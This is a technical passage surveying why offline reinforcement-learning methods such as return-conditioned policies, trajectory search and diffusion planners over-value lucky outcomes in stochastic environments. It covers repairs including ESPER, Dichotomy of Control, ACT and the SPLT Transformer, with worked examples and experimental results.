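Every chance outcome adds branches to the tree. In backgammon, with an average of about 20 legal moves and 21 distinct dice rolls, one move and one roll give about 420 continuations, and two of each give about 176,400. A search with 1,600 simulations can visit only a small part of these, so it depends heavily on the policy network to identify good moves and on the value network to evaluate positions.

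In DeepMind's pseudocode, each simulation adds one node to the tree, either a decision node or a chance node. A line of play ten moves long therefore takes 20 simulations instead of ten, even if each move has only one outcome. Rezende and colleagues designed their search so that chance nodes needed no extra network evaluations per simulation.

A short search can also miss a rare outcome that the model predicts correctly. Suppose an action has a 5 per cent chance of causing a crash and the search tries it 12 times. If outcomes are drawn at random, there is a 54 per cent chance that none of the 12 is a crash. A search that compares several risky actions will tend to favour one whose draws were lucky, which is the optimizer's curse again. Ozair and colleagues' more even sampling can miss the crash too, because their rule would first select it on the nineteenth or twentieth visit.

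Stochastic MuZero has some protection because its network also predicts a value for the afterstate, which should already include the risk of a crash. But this prediction's weight in the average shrinks with each simulation. Rezende and colleagues calculate a chance node's value by weighting each branch's value by its predicted probability, however often the search has visited it. This method is safer for tasks with rare disasters.

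### Codes that hide an outcome or reveal too much

The number of codes limits how many outcomes the model can distinguish. Stochastic MuZero used 32 in every experiment, which was enough for backgammon's 21 rolls and for the at most 30 outcomes in 2048, where a new tile is a 2 or a 4 and can land on up to 15 empty squares. A street with several cars and pedestrians has far more than 32 possible next situations, so some of them must share a code. Ozair and colleagues describe the codebook's size as a trade-off, since a larger codebook captures more detail but makes the search require more computation.

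Rare outcomes are the least likely to have their own code, because they contribute little to the average training loss. If a car brakes hard once in a thousand recordings, giving hard and gentle braking the same code barely affects the loss, even if the difference determines whether the agent crashes.

Even slightly inaccurate codes can reintroduce the confounding. Suppose the code is wrong about the bear 10 per cent of the time, at random, while the recorded agent saw the bear itself and chose correctly 90 per cent of the time. One in ten bears with the code "grizzly" is then a teddy. But the agent hugged 90 per cent of those teddies and only 10 per cent of the grizzlies, so half of the bears it hugged under this code were teddies. The model therefore predicts 0.25 for hugging, when the true average is −0.35. Under the code "teddy", it predicts 0.98 instead of 0.85.

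The planner now hugs after either code and values the forest at about 0.62. This is more than the 0.6 for staying at home, so it makes the same mistake as the planner with no codes. Rezende and colleagues warn more generally that a cluster number may not block the hidden cause unless the model can perfectly reconstruct the clustered quantity from it.

A code can also contain too much. If the encoder receives the agent's next action, or anything computed from it, the code may record what the agent did as well as what happened to it. A code for "met a teddy and hugged it" already includes the choice the planner is supposed to make. The recordings contain no example in which that code is followed by running, so the model has to guess what running would lead to, as it did when the agent in the maze stopped exploring. The builder can prevent this by giving the encoder only what was observable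 before the next action.

The opposite leak occurs when information about the outcome gets into codes meant to represent the agent's actions. *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (2025) describes a planner whose codes stand for macro-actions, which are short sequences of actions. If the encoder also receives the return, the same sequence in the same state can get one code when it went well and another when it went badly. A planner that searches for the best code would then pick the one associated with the good outcome, even though the agent can't control which outcome occurs. In this planner, the encoder therefore assigns the code without receiving the return.

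Even when the codes are good, the search needs to treat another player's decisions separately from chance. In DeepMind's pseudocode for backgammon, chance nodes cover only the dice. The opponent's moves have their own decision nodes, and values change sign between the two players, so the search models an opponent who also tries to win. For Leduc poker, a small card game with hidden cards, the pseudocode adds neural fictitious self-play, in which the agent learns to respond to an average of its own past strategies. Treating the opponent's bets as dice rolls would mean assuming that the opponent keeps betting the same way however the agent plays.

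## Diagnosing and repairing policies conditioned on a target return

A return-conditioned policy given a high target return repeats the actions that preceded high returns in its training data, including risky actions that succeeded by luck.

### What the policy learns from the recordings

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the policy learns P(a | s, R), the probability that the recorded agent took action a in state s, given that it went on to collect return R. There are two ways to write the probability of seeing both a and R from state s:

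P(R | s) × P(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a)

Dividing by P(R | s) gives the formula that Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use in their analysis:

P(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

Here β(a | s) is the behaviour policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and P(R | s, a) is the probability of collecting return R after that action if the behaviour policy also chooses all later actions. P(R | s) is the same for every action, so the return-conditioned policy favours actions that the behaviour policy took often and that often led to exactly R.

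An action's value is the sum of R × P(R | s, a) over every return R it can lead to, but the policy's formula uses only the probability of the target return. Suppose a safe action always gives a return of 0.9, while a gamble gives 1 with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise 0. If the user asks for a return of 1, only the gamble can reach it, so the policy always gambles and gets an average return of 0.1.

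In this example, a target of 0.9 works if the user knows to ask for it. In some other tasks, no target works. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between two actions that each give a reward of either 1 or 0. Suppose the better action gives 1 in 90 per cent of cases, but the recorded agent chose it only 10 per cent of the time. The worse action gives 1 in 10 per cent of cases, and the agent chose it 90 per cent of the time. Both actions then account for the same number of recorded successes (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1). A policy asked for 1 therefore picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, although always choosing the better action would average 0.9. The only other target is 0, which makes the policy choose the worse action about 99 per cent of the time.

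In longer tasks, the agent usually subtracts each reward it receives from the target, which can lead to odd behaviour. Suppose it plays two rounds, and in each it can take a certain 1 or gamble on a 25 per cent chance of 3. The user asks for a total of 3. If the agent wins 3 in the first round, its remaining target is 0, so the policy gambles again, because only a lost gamble pays exactly 0. If the user had asked for 4 and the agent had lost its first gamble, no action could reach the remaining target. P(R | s) would then be 0, the formula would be undefined, and the network's choice would have no basis in the training data.

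New versions of the Decision Transformer keep this basic design. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) removes past targets from the network's input because they are redundant and harm performance, but the policy still receives the current target, so the formula still applies.

### The gambling task

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) built a task with a single decision among three actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. One gamble gives 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The other gamble averages −5 and never gives exactly 1. The agent that generated the data chose each action a third of the time.

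If the user asks for a return of 1, the formula gives the safe action a weight of 1/3 × 1 and the first gamble a weight of 1/3 × 1/2. The other gamble gets a weight of zero. The policy therefore takes the safe action two thirds of the time and gambles one third of the time. Its average return is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

This is better than the recorded agent's average of −2.17, but the policy could have earned 1 every time. Conditioning on a return of 1 doesn't distinguish safe actions from winning gambles, because it leaves out the losing gambles, which have a different return.

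The result also depends on how the recorded agent behaved. If it had taken the safe action 90 per cent of the time and each gamble 5 per cent of the time, the policy would gamble in only 2.7 per cent of cases and earn about 0.91. A good score may therefore reflect careful behaviour in the recordings. More recordings from the same agent wouldn't help, because they wouldn't change any of the probabilities in the formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists this as a fundamental limitation of the Decision Transformer that methods based on Bellman's equation don't share.

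### Which goals a policy can reliably achieve

Paster and colleagues proved a theorem that covers any goal, such as a return, a final position or membership in a group of similar episodes. A goal is reliably achievable if a policy asked for it reaches it in every episode. They showed that this is true if and only if conditioning on the goal leaves the environment's transitions unchanged:

P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, goal reached)

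The theorem assumes that the goal occurs in the data and that the policy exactly reproduces the action probabilities of the successful episodes. The probability of an episode is the product of its action probabilities and its transition probabilities. The policy copies the action probabilities from the successful episodes, but the transition probabilities come from the real environment. If the transition probabilities in the successful episodes match those of the environment, the policy produces the same kinds of episodes and always reaches the goal. Otherwise, some episodes will miss it.

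In the gambling task, the first gamble pays off in half of all recordings but in every recording with a return of 1. Conditioning on that return changes the transition probabilities in the data, so the policy can't achieve it reliably. A builder can make the same comparison before training by selecting the episodes with returns near the intended target and checking whether actions had better outcomes there than the same actions in the same states did across all episodes. In the driving task, for example, the car ahead accelerates in half of all episodes, but in far more than half of those where close following earned a high return.

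The theorem requires a policy that remembers the whole episode. Paster and colleagues originally claimed that the current state was enough, but corrected this after *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample. An agent chooses 0 or 1 twice in a deterministic environment. Episodes 0-0 and 1-1 form one group, and 0-1 and 1-0 form another. A policy without memory that imitates the first group picks 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, so half of its episodes belong to the second group. A policy that remembers its first choice can repeat it and so stay in the first group.

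### How much randomness is too much

A little randomness may do little harm. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a guarantee for tasks with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, under three conditions:

- **Near-determinism.** After any state and action, the reward and the next state follow a fixed rule with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The starting state may be random.
- **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the behaviour policy reaches the requested return with a probability of at least α.
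- **Consistent targets.** The agent reduces the target by each reward it receives.

The policy's shortfall then has a limit:

requested return − average return earned ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

With 10 steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a maximum possible return of 10. If only one episode in a hundred reaches the target (α = 0.01), the limit rises to 10.2, which is more than the maximum return and so guarantees nothing. Asking for a higher return usually lowers α, which weakens the guarantee.

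The harm doesn't necessarily shrink as lucky outcomes become rarer. Suppose the safe action gives a return of 0.99, and the gamble gives 1 once in a hundred tries and 0 otherwise. The environment is almost deterministic, but a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always gambles and averages only 0.01. The value of ε is 0.01, but if half of the recorded actions were gambles, α is only 0.005, so the ratio ε/α remains large.

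In a deterministic environment, ε is 0 and the policy achieves whatever return the user requests, as long as that return occurs in the data. The policy is optimal if the user requests the highest achievable return, but that return may almost never occur in the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which the first decision leads either to a better branch, where each good move gives a reward of 1, or to a worse one, where it gives 0.5. The recorded agent makes the good move 10 per cent of the time in the better branch and half the time in the worse one, so a return of 3 is about 16 times as likely after the worse first decision. In a 20-step episode, only a target above 10 would favour the better branch, and fewer than one recorded episode in ten billion achieves such a return.

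### How ESPER separates skill from luck

Paster and colleagues' repair, called ESPER, replaces each episode's return with the average return of episodes that show similar behaviour. It has three stages.

**1. Group the episodes.** A clustering network reads each recorded episode and assigns it to a cluster. Two other networks receive the cluster number. One uses it, together with the current state, to predict the recorded agent's action. The other uses it, together with the states and actions so far, to predict the next state. The clustering network minimises

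−β₁ log P(action | state, cluster) + β₂ log P(next state | history, action, cluster)

where β₁ and β₂ set the weight of each part. The first part rewards clusters that help to predict the agent's actions. The second penalises clusters that help to predict what the environment did. Meanwhile, the network that predicts the next state keeps trying to improve, so if the cluster number contains any information about luck, it will learn to use it. Training of this kind, where two networks pursue opposite aims, is called adversarial. Without the first part, the clustering network could simply put every episode into the same cluster.

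**2. Average the returns.** Another network learns the average return of the episodes in each cluster. In practice, it also takes the first state and action as input and estimates the remaining return at every step of an episode.

**3. Train the policy.** The policy learns to predict the recorded action from the state and this average. Training is the same as for an ordinary return-conditioned policy, but the user now asks for a high average return.

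In the gambling task, ESPER can put all episodes with the same action into one cluster. A lucky gamble then gets the same label as an unlucky one, −2.5, and only the safe action gets the label 1.

When an agent can react to events, the clusters need to represent policies instead of individual actions. In the forest with two bears, if the recorded agent chose correctly 90 per cent of the time, 90 per cent of the episodes with a hug would involve teddies, so a cluster of those episodes would give information about which bear appeared. ESPER's training penalises such clusters. Clustering the episodes by whether the choice was right avoids the penalty, because each cluster would contain equal numbers of teddies and grizzlies. The average return is 0.5 for right choices and −0.25 for wrong ones, so a policy conditioned on a return of 0.5 makes the right choice with either bear.

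### What the experiments found

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the gambling task and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly, except that it has a 20 per cent chance of not placing a piece in the rightmost column when it should. Half of the data comes from a nearly optimal player and half from one that puts every piece in that column and relies on the opponent failing to block it. The reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In a shortened version of 2048, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it creates a 128 tile and 0 otherwise.

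The table shows the best average return for each method. CQL, or Conservative Q-Learning, learns the values of actions and is designed to keep its estimates low.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 (at most 0.2 according to the text) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The gambling score varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.24, so −0.02 is compatible with the calculated −0.17.

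The Connect Four result for the Decision Transformer is uncertain. Paster and colleagues' table gives an average return of 0.8, but in the text they report at most 0.2, which they equate with winning 60 per cent of games. A return of 0.8 would mean winning about 90 per cent. Their return-conditioned policy with a simpler network scored 0.24, which suggests that the text is right and the table contains an error, but they don't explain the difference. ESPER comes first with either number, but the Decision Transformer beats CQL only if the table is right.

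They also varied the amount of data from 250,000 to 5 million frames. The return-conditioned policy did no better with 20 times as much data, as the formula predicts. With more data, ESPER's actual returns moved closer to its target returns.

Another test compared several versions of ESPER trained on the gambling task with different settings. The versions whose cluster numbers helped to predict the next state performed worse. A builder can check for this warning sign using only the recordings. If the next state is easier to predict with the cluster number than without it, the clusters probably reflect luck.

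ESPER should lose little performance in deterministic environments, because the cluster number can't improve a good prediction of the next state there, so each episode can have its own cluster and keep its original return. On nine datasets from simulated walking and running tasks, ESPER's scores were broadly similar to the Decision Transformer's, though some were noticeably higher and others noticeably lower.

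The method needs a fairly good prediction of the next state, and Paster and colleagues warn that it may fail where such predictions are hard to learn. Results can also vary because adversarial training is sensitive to its settings and the same data can be grouped in many different ways.

Yang and colleagues add two objections. First, policies with the same average return become indistinguishable. A driver who passes an obstacle on the left may have the same label as one who passes on the right, so the user can't ask for one or the other. Second, ESPER controls for luck in the next state but not in the reward. This is a gap in the theory, but it may matter less in practice. In the published pseudocode, the clustering network receives only states and actions, so the clusters can't reflect luck that affects only the reward, and the second stage averages that luck out.

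### Dichotomy of Control

Yang and colleagues' own repair, Dichotomy of Control, removes both kinds of luck and doesn't use the return as a label. An encoder summarises the rest of each recorded episode as a vector z, and the policy learns to predict actions from z and what has happened so far. The training objective requires that, once the history, the current state and the action are known, z gives no further information about the next reward or the next state. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

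MI(rₜ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0 and MI(sₜ₊₁ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

Two more networks let the agent choose a good z, so the user doesn't need to guess which return is achievable. One network generates plausible vectors from the starting state, and the other predicts the average return V(z) for each. The agent samples many vectors, keeps the one with the highest V(z) and follows the corresponding policy for the whole episode.

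Yang and colleagues proved that V(z) equals the policy's actual average return, so the optimism gap is zero. Their proof assumes that both conditions hold exactly, that the networks have no errors, and that rewards and transitions have the same probabilities in the data as in the environment. Confounding can violate the last assumption, for example if human drivers in the recordings braked because they saw something the sensors missed.

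Errors in V(z) can also bring back some optimism. The agent keeps the highest of many estimates, so the optimizer's curse applies, and sampling more vectors may make the overestimate larger.

The first test of Dichotomy of Control used the problem with two actions that give a reward of 1 or 0, where no target return works. With only 1,000 recorded choices, the method came close to the best possible performance at every probability tested, while the return-conditioned policy chose each action half the time.

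The next experiment used FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent often slips sideways. The data came from 100 episodes by a trained agent that took random actions part of the time. With 30 per cent random actions, Dichotomy of Control and the Decision Transformer performed similarly. With 50 per cent, Dichotomy of Control was better at every level of slipperiness. With 70 per cent, the Decision Transformer had little advantage over copying the recorded agent, while Dichotomy of Control still learned a reasonable policy. A test that uses only recordings of skilled behaviour could therefore miss the problem.

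Dichotomy of Control also generally beat the Decision Transformer on simulated robots with noise added to their actions, with larger gains on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid. Yang and colleagues didn't include ESPER in these comparisons. They acknowledge that their method can't combine the good parts of different episodes, such as a good start from one and a good finish from another.

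### Replacing returns with advantages

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *ACT*, keep the Transformer but label each action with its advantage, the difference between the action's value and the value of the state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means the action is better on average than what the agent would otherwise do. The method first learns Q and V from the recordings, then labels every recorded action with its advantage and trains a Transformer to predict actions from these labels. Another network estimates the highest advantage available in each state, and the agent uses this estimate as its target when it acts.

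Since Q averages over everything that can happen after an action, one lucky outcome can't raise the action's label much. But Gao and colleagues also offer advantage estimates that use the rewards that followed in the same episode. At one extreme, the label is the episode's remaining return minus V(s). They point out that this is equivalent to conditioning on the return, because V(s) doesn't depend on the action.

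The gambling task shows the difference. The recorded agent's average return is −2.17, so this is the value of the starting state.

| Recorded episode | Return | ESPER's cluster average | Return minus V(s) | Q(s, a) − V(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| First gamble, won | 1 | −2.5 | 3.17 | −0.33 |
| First gamble, lost | −6 | −2.5 | −3.83 | −0.33 |

Subtracting V(s) from the return still gives the lucky gamble the same label as the safe action. Only ESPER's average return and the difference between the two learned values give the lucky and unlucky gambles the same low label.

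A setting in the value training can also reintroduce optimism. At 0.5, V(s) is an ordinary average over the recorded actions and outcomes. Higher settings give more weight to good results so that V(s) reflects the best recorded actions, but they would also favour lucky outcomes, because Gao and colleagues fit V(s) to individual recorded outcomes. They kept the setting at 0.5 in their tests with random outcomes, and anyone using the method in a stochastic environment should do the same.

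In the shortened version of 2048, ACT learned to create the 128 tile in every game and did better than ESPER. It also outperformed the Decision Transformer on simulated robots with noisy actions. A policy that copied only the best 10 per cent of recorded episodes got sharply worse on these tasks as training continued, which Gao and colleagues attribute to overfitting to episodes with high returns.

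ACT was less successful when the whole reward arrived at the end of an episode. Over four such deterministic tasks, the Decision Transformer averaged 88.0, ACT 81.7, IQL (another method that learns values) 62.7 and CQL 13.4. Errors can accumulate when the final reward is propagated back through many steps of learned values, whereas the return of a complete episode already includes that reward. Gao and colleagues used the return minus V(s) as the label for these tasks. This was safe because the tasks had no random outcomes, but in a task with both late rewards and a lot of luck, a builder would have to choose between labels distorted by luck and learned values that can accumulate errors.

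### Learning the values of actions directly

A builder can also drop the target return and choose the action with the highest learned value. Value learning moves Q(s, a) towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Won and lost gambles both update the same estimate, so it settles at their average of −2.5. CQL, a value-learning method, therefore solved the gambling task perfectly.

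Value learning needs enough recordings of each important state and action, and it can combine parts of different episodes. It doesn't need a nearly deterministic environment, a well-chosen target or any recorded episode with a high return. In the example where fewer than one episode in ten billion reached the right target, it would need only a reasonable number of recordings of each move.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed this in a deterministic navigation task. The agent received a reward of 1 for each step in a goal area and −1 for each step in a ring around it. The data came from a random walk, which usually spent more time in the ring than in the goal. Almost no recorded episode had a positive return, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to achieve one. Value learning also did better than return conditioning on most of the standard benchmark data they tried, although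 none of those tasks had random transitions.

The main weakness of value learning is unstable training. Each value estimate depends on other estimates, so errors can spread, especially to actions that the data hardly covers. The Decision Transformer beat both value-learning methods on a task where a robotic hand manipulates a pen, given only 25 human demonstrations. With 5,000 demonstrations from a trained agent, the value-learning methods did better. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that return conditioning is an excellent practical choice for nearly deterministic tasks with good data, but not a general method.

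Averaging over luck also doesn't guarantee a good policy. CQL does this, but it scored only 0.61 in Connect Four and 0.70 in 2048. These weaknesses are probably specific to CQL, since ACT also uses learned values and solved 2048.

### Conditioning on success instead of a high return

The most recent theoretical work explains why conditioning sometimes helps even when outcomes are random. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies episodes that either succeed or fail. The new policy imitates the actions in successful episodes, so each action's probability is

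β(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

This is the earlier formula with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The probability of reaching the target is then the action's value, so the formula fully accounts for that value. Russo proves that conditioning exactly on success never makes a policy worse, even in a stochastic environment.

But the improvement may be small. If two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time and the recorded agent chose them equally often, conditioning on success raises the success rate from 50 to only 50.005 per cent. Always choosing the better action would achieve 50.5 per cent.

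Repeating the conditioning on data collected by each new policy can help. In the earlier example with success rates of 90 and 10 per cent, the recorded agent succeeded 18 per cent of the time. One round of conditioning raises this to 50 per cent, a second to 82 per cent and a third to 89 per cent. Collecting the new data requires access to the environment, and Russo notes that progress could stall because nothing forces the agent to keep exploring. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) studies how fast such a process converges.

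The guarantee also covers tasks with many possible returns if the builder defines success correctly. Russo's method rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each episode a success with a probability equal to its return. The safe action, which returns 0.9, is therefore labelled a success 90 per cent of the time, and the gamble, which has a 10 per cent chance of returning 1, is labelled a success 10 per cent of the time. If the recorded agent chose each action half the time, a policy conditioned on success takes the safe action in 90 per cent of cases and gets an average return of 0.82. With the same data, the average was 0.1 when the user asked for a return of 1.

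Practitioners more often count an episode as a success if its return exceeds a threshold, but the guarantee then no longer holds. Russo gives an example with 100 actions, where one reliably returns about 0.9 and the other 99 average 0.5 but often return close to 0 or 1. A moderately high threshold works better than the random labels, because the reliable action nearly always exceeds it and the others mostly don't. If the threshold is too high, the others exceed it more often than the reliable action does, and the trained policy performs worse than the one that collected the data.

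Russo also offers a way to check for improvement without running the new policy. In each state, the builder calculates

Σ β(a | s) × (new probability of a / β(a | s) − 1)²

If success is defined correctly, this measure of how much the policy changed equals the relative improvement from choosing one action with the new policy and all later actions with the old one. The measure is 0.0001 in the example with nearly equal actions, so a builder would know that conditioning had achieved almost nothing. If success is instead defined by a threshold, a large change is not evidence of improvement, because the policy may have moved towards gambles.

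Fine-tuning a language model on its own successful answers is another form of success conditioning. Each word or word fragment the model chooses is added to the text, so the transitions are deterministic. Russo shows that in this case, small errors in imitating the successful answers cause only a limited loss of performance. The guarantee is weaker when transitions are random, because successful episodes can pass through lucky situations that the new policy will meet less often. Paster and colleagues list conversations among the tasks with random outcomes, since the model doesn't control how the other person replies.

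## Diagnosing and repairing planners that search over generated trajectories

A planner that keeps the best of several generated futures selects the environment's responses along with the agent's actions. It can therefore choose actions with poor expected returns even if the generator gives every outcome its correct probability.

### How reward-guided beam search selects luck

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer. It divides the range of every state variable, action variable and reward into bins, so a recorded episode becomes a sequence of tokens. A Transformer learns to predict each token from the ones before it. For planning, each step also gets a token for the remaining return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come in that episode.

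Ordinary beam search keeps the most likely sequences. Janner and colleagues changed the criterion:

1. The search extends each sequence by one whole step, using likely tokens for the state, action, reward and remaining return.
2. It adds up the rewards in each sequence and the predicted remaining return.
3. It keeps the sequences with the highest totals and extends them again.

The agent executes the first action of the best sequence, observes the real result and repeats the search.

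Because the model generates actions in the same way as states, the planner rarely considers actions missing from the recordings. Janner and colleagues present this as an advantage over planners that optimise actions freely and so exploit errors in the model. But the planner can still favour actions that succeeded only by luck, because the recordings include lucky episodes. The model's estimates of the remaining return have the same weakness, since it learns them from the returns of single episodes, which depend partly on luck.

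In a minimal example from Villaflor and colleagues, an agent chooses once between a risky action, whose reward is 10 or −10 with equal probability, and a safe action, whose reward is 6 or 4 with equal probability. The average rewards are 0 and 5. If the agent in the recorded data chose at random, a perfect model generates four futures, each with probability 1/4. The search keeps the future with a reward of 10, so the agent takes the risky action. Its optimism gap is 10, and its average reward is 5 lower than if it had taken the safe action.

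More search lowers the agent's average return. If the planner draws n futures at random and keeps the best, it takes the risky action whenever at least one pays 10 or all pay −10. The agent earns an average of 2.5 with one future, about 1.6 with four, and 0.05 with sixteen, while the predicted return approaches 10.

The Trajectory Transformer already provides the predictions a correct planner needs. It predicts each state only from what came before it, so the planner can fix the first action, sample many next states and average the returns. In the example, the averages are 0 and 5. Longer plans need the same separation between chosen actions and sampled states at every step, as in a tree with chance nodes.

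Janner and colleagues also use the model to reach goals, by placing the desired final state at the start of the sequence. Every later prediction can then depend on that state, including predictions of what the environment does. This is harmless in a deterministic maze, but when outcomes are random, the model makes the same error as return-conditioned policies and generates the lucky outcomes that lead to the goal.

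### How a diffusion planner guides the environment

Diffuser, the planner from *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022), represents a plan as an array with one column for each time step, which holds both the state and the action. *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion* (2025) states the distribution that the guided planner samples from:

p̃(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(J(x))

Here x is the whole array, p(x) is its probability under the unguided model, and J(x) is the guide function, such as a predicted return. In the procedure that *Simple Hierarchical Planning with Diffusion* (2024) explains, each round of refinement has two steps: the planner shifts the array along the gradient of J to raise the predicted return, and it resets the first state to the agent's real one. After refinement, the agent executes the first action and plans again.

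The gradient acts on every entry that affects the predicted return. In the driving task, the planner can raise the return by changing the following car's acceleration or by moving the lead car further down the road. The agent controls only that acceleration.

If J is the return in the two-action example, the four futures have weights of e¹⁰, e⁻¹⁰, e⁶ and e⁴, and 98 per cent of the sampled plans start with the risky action. Dividing the return by a constant before using it as J weakens the guidance but barely helps. With the best constant, about 18, only 53 per cent of the plans start with the safe action, and the agent earns 2.7 on average, compared with 2.5 with no guidance.

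Some planners select by return again after guidance. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a planner that generates several guided trajectories and executes the first action of the one with the highest predicted return. In the example, this second selection would undo the benefit of weak guidance. Among 16 plans sampled with the best constant, at least one has a return of 10 in 99.9 per cent of cases, and the planner would choose such a plan.

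This kind of overoptimism does not arise if each action has only one possible result. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) assumes this, since it defines the next state as a fixed function of the state and action. An action sequence then has only one future, so choosing the future is the same as choosing the actions.

Repairing a diffusion planner takes more care than repairing the Trajectory Transformer. Fixing a whole action sequence, letting the model fill in the states many times, and averaging the returns can still overestimate the sequence's value. Diffuser generates all time steps together, as Janner notes, so a later action can influence the model's prediction of an earlier outcome. In the forest with two bears, if the recorded agent chose correctly 90 per cent of the time, fixing "visit, then hug" would make the model fill in a teddy that often. The estimate would again be 0.85,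 although the sequence earns 0.25 on average.

A builder can avoid this by fixing only the first action and letting the unguided model generate everything else. The average return is then the value of that action if the agent afterwards behaves as it did in the recordings. For visiting the forest, that value is 0.425, which is below the best possible value of 0.5, but the agent can achieve it.

### The soft version of the same mistake

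The formula for diffusion guidance also appears in control as inference, a theory that treats planning as a problem in probability. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a yes-or-no variable to each time step that records whether the step was "optimal", and sets the probability of "yes" to exp(r), where r is the reward. The planner assumes that every step was optimal and uses Bayes' rule to infer the trajectory:

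p(trajectory | all steps optimal) ∝ p(s₁) × Π p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × exp(Σ r(sₜ, aₜ))

Control as inference selects actions by assuming that the plan succeeds. In a deterministic environment, this favours the action sequences with the highest return. In a random one, the planner infers the environment's outcomes, as well as the actions, from the assumption of success. Janner and colleagues point out that their reward-guided beam search corresponds to control as inference, with the probability of optimality replacing the transition probability.

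Levine works backwards from the end of the plan to find the value the planner gives to each action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

This formula replaces the E[V(s′)] in Bellman's equation with the logarithm of an average of exponentials. A single very good outcome can dominate that average even if terrible outcomes are likely. Levine calls the resulting behaviour risk-seeking.

A builder can adjust the effect with a temperature c, which divides the rewards before the exponential. An action with random return R then has a score of

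c × log E[exp(R/c)]

The score is close to the best possible return when c is small and close to the average return when c is large. For large c, it exceeds the average by roughly the variance divided by 2c. The variance is 100 for the risky action and 1 for the safe one.

| Temperature c | Score of risky action | Score of safe action | Sampled plans that start with the safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
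| 1 | 9.31 | 5.43 | 2% |
| 10 | 4.34 | 5.05 | 52% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 51% |
| True average | 0 | 5 | |

The agent stops preferring the risky action at a temperature of about 8. But if it samples its plan, as a diffusion planner does, no single temperature gives both correct values and good behaviour. A low temperature makes it favour plans that rely on luck, and a high one makes it choose almost at random. Always taking the action with the highest score avoids this randomness, but the agent still needs a suitable temperature, which depends on the units of the reward. For example, multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the agent choose the risky action again at a temperature of 10.

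Levine explains the error as an assumption that the agent can change the environment's probabilities in exchange for a penalty. In the example, raising a 50 per cent chance of winning to near certainty carries a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69, when c is 1, so the risky action scores 10 − 0.69 = 9.31. A prize of 10 would outweigh a much larger penalty.

His correction is to require that the environment's probabilities stay the same and to infer only the policy. The formula becomes

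Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

The maximum over actions can stay soft. In the example, the values are now 0 and 5, so an agent with a temperature of 1 picks the safe action 99.3 per cent of the time. The temperature now affects only how randomly the agent acts.

### Separate codes for the driver and the traffic

Villaflor and colleagues designed the SPLT Transformer, a trajectory generator with separate models for the agent's behaviour (its policy) and the world. Each model has an encoder that turns a recorded stretch of driving into a code of at most four binary digits. A policy code might represent whether the agent follows closely or keeps its distance, and a world code might represent whether the car ahead brakes.

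The planner generates a future by picking one policy code and one world code and keeping both fixed. The policy model predicts an action from the history and the policy code. The world model then predicts the next state, the reward and the remaining return from the history, the actions and the world code. The two models alternate until the planning horizon. The plan is closed-loop because the policy model receives each predicted state, so a policy code can describe a driver who reacts to the traffic.

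Each model has 16 possible codes, so there are at most 256 combinations, and a graphics processor can generate them all at once. The computation grows linearly with the length of the plan, whereas a full search tree grows exponentially. In exchange, the planner considers only 16 kinds of behaviour and 16 ways the traffic can develop.

If R(i, j) is the predicted return for policy code i and world code j, the planner finds

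maxᵢ minⱼ R(i, j)

The planner finds the worst predicted return for each policy code and chooses the code whose worst return is highest. The agent executes the first action, and the planner repeats the calculation at the next time step. In the example with two actions, the worst returns are −10 and 4, so the agent takes the safe action.

### What the driving experiments found

In the braking task, each run lasts up to ten seconds. Villaflor and colleagues collected about 100,000 steps of data from controllers that ranged from cautious to so aggressive that they sometimes crashed. They trained each method three times and tested it in 100 runs each time.

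| Method | Average return | Runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| SPLT Transformer | 78.5 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, maximum recorded return | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, average return of the best controller | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 91.7% |
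| Imitation of the recorded drivers | 58.0 | 100% |
| Best controller in the data | 78.6 | 100% |

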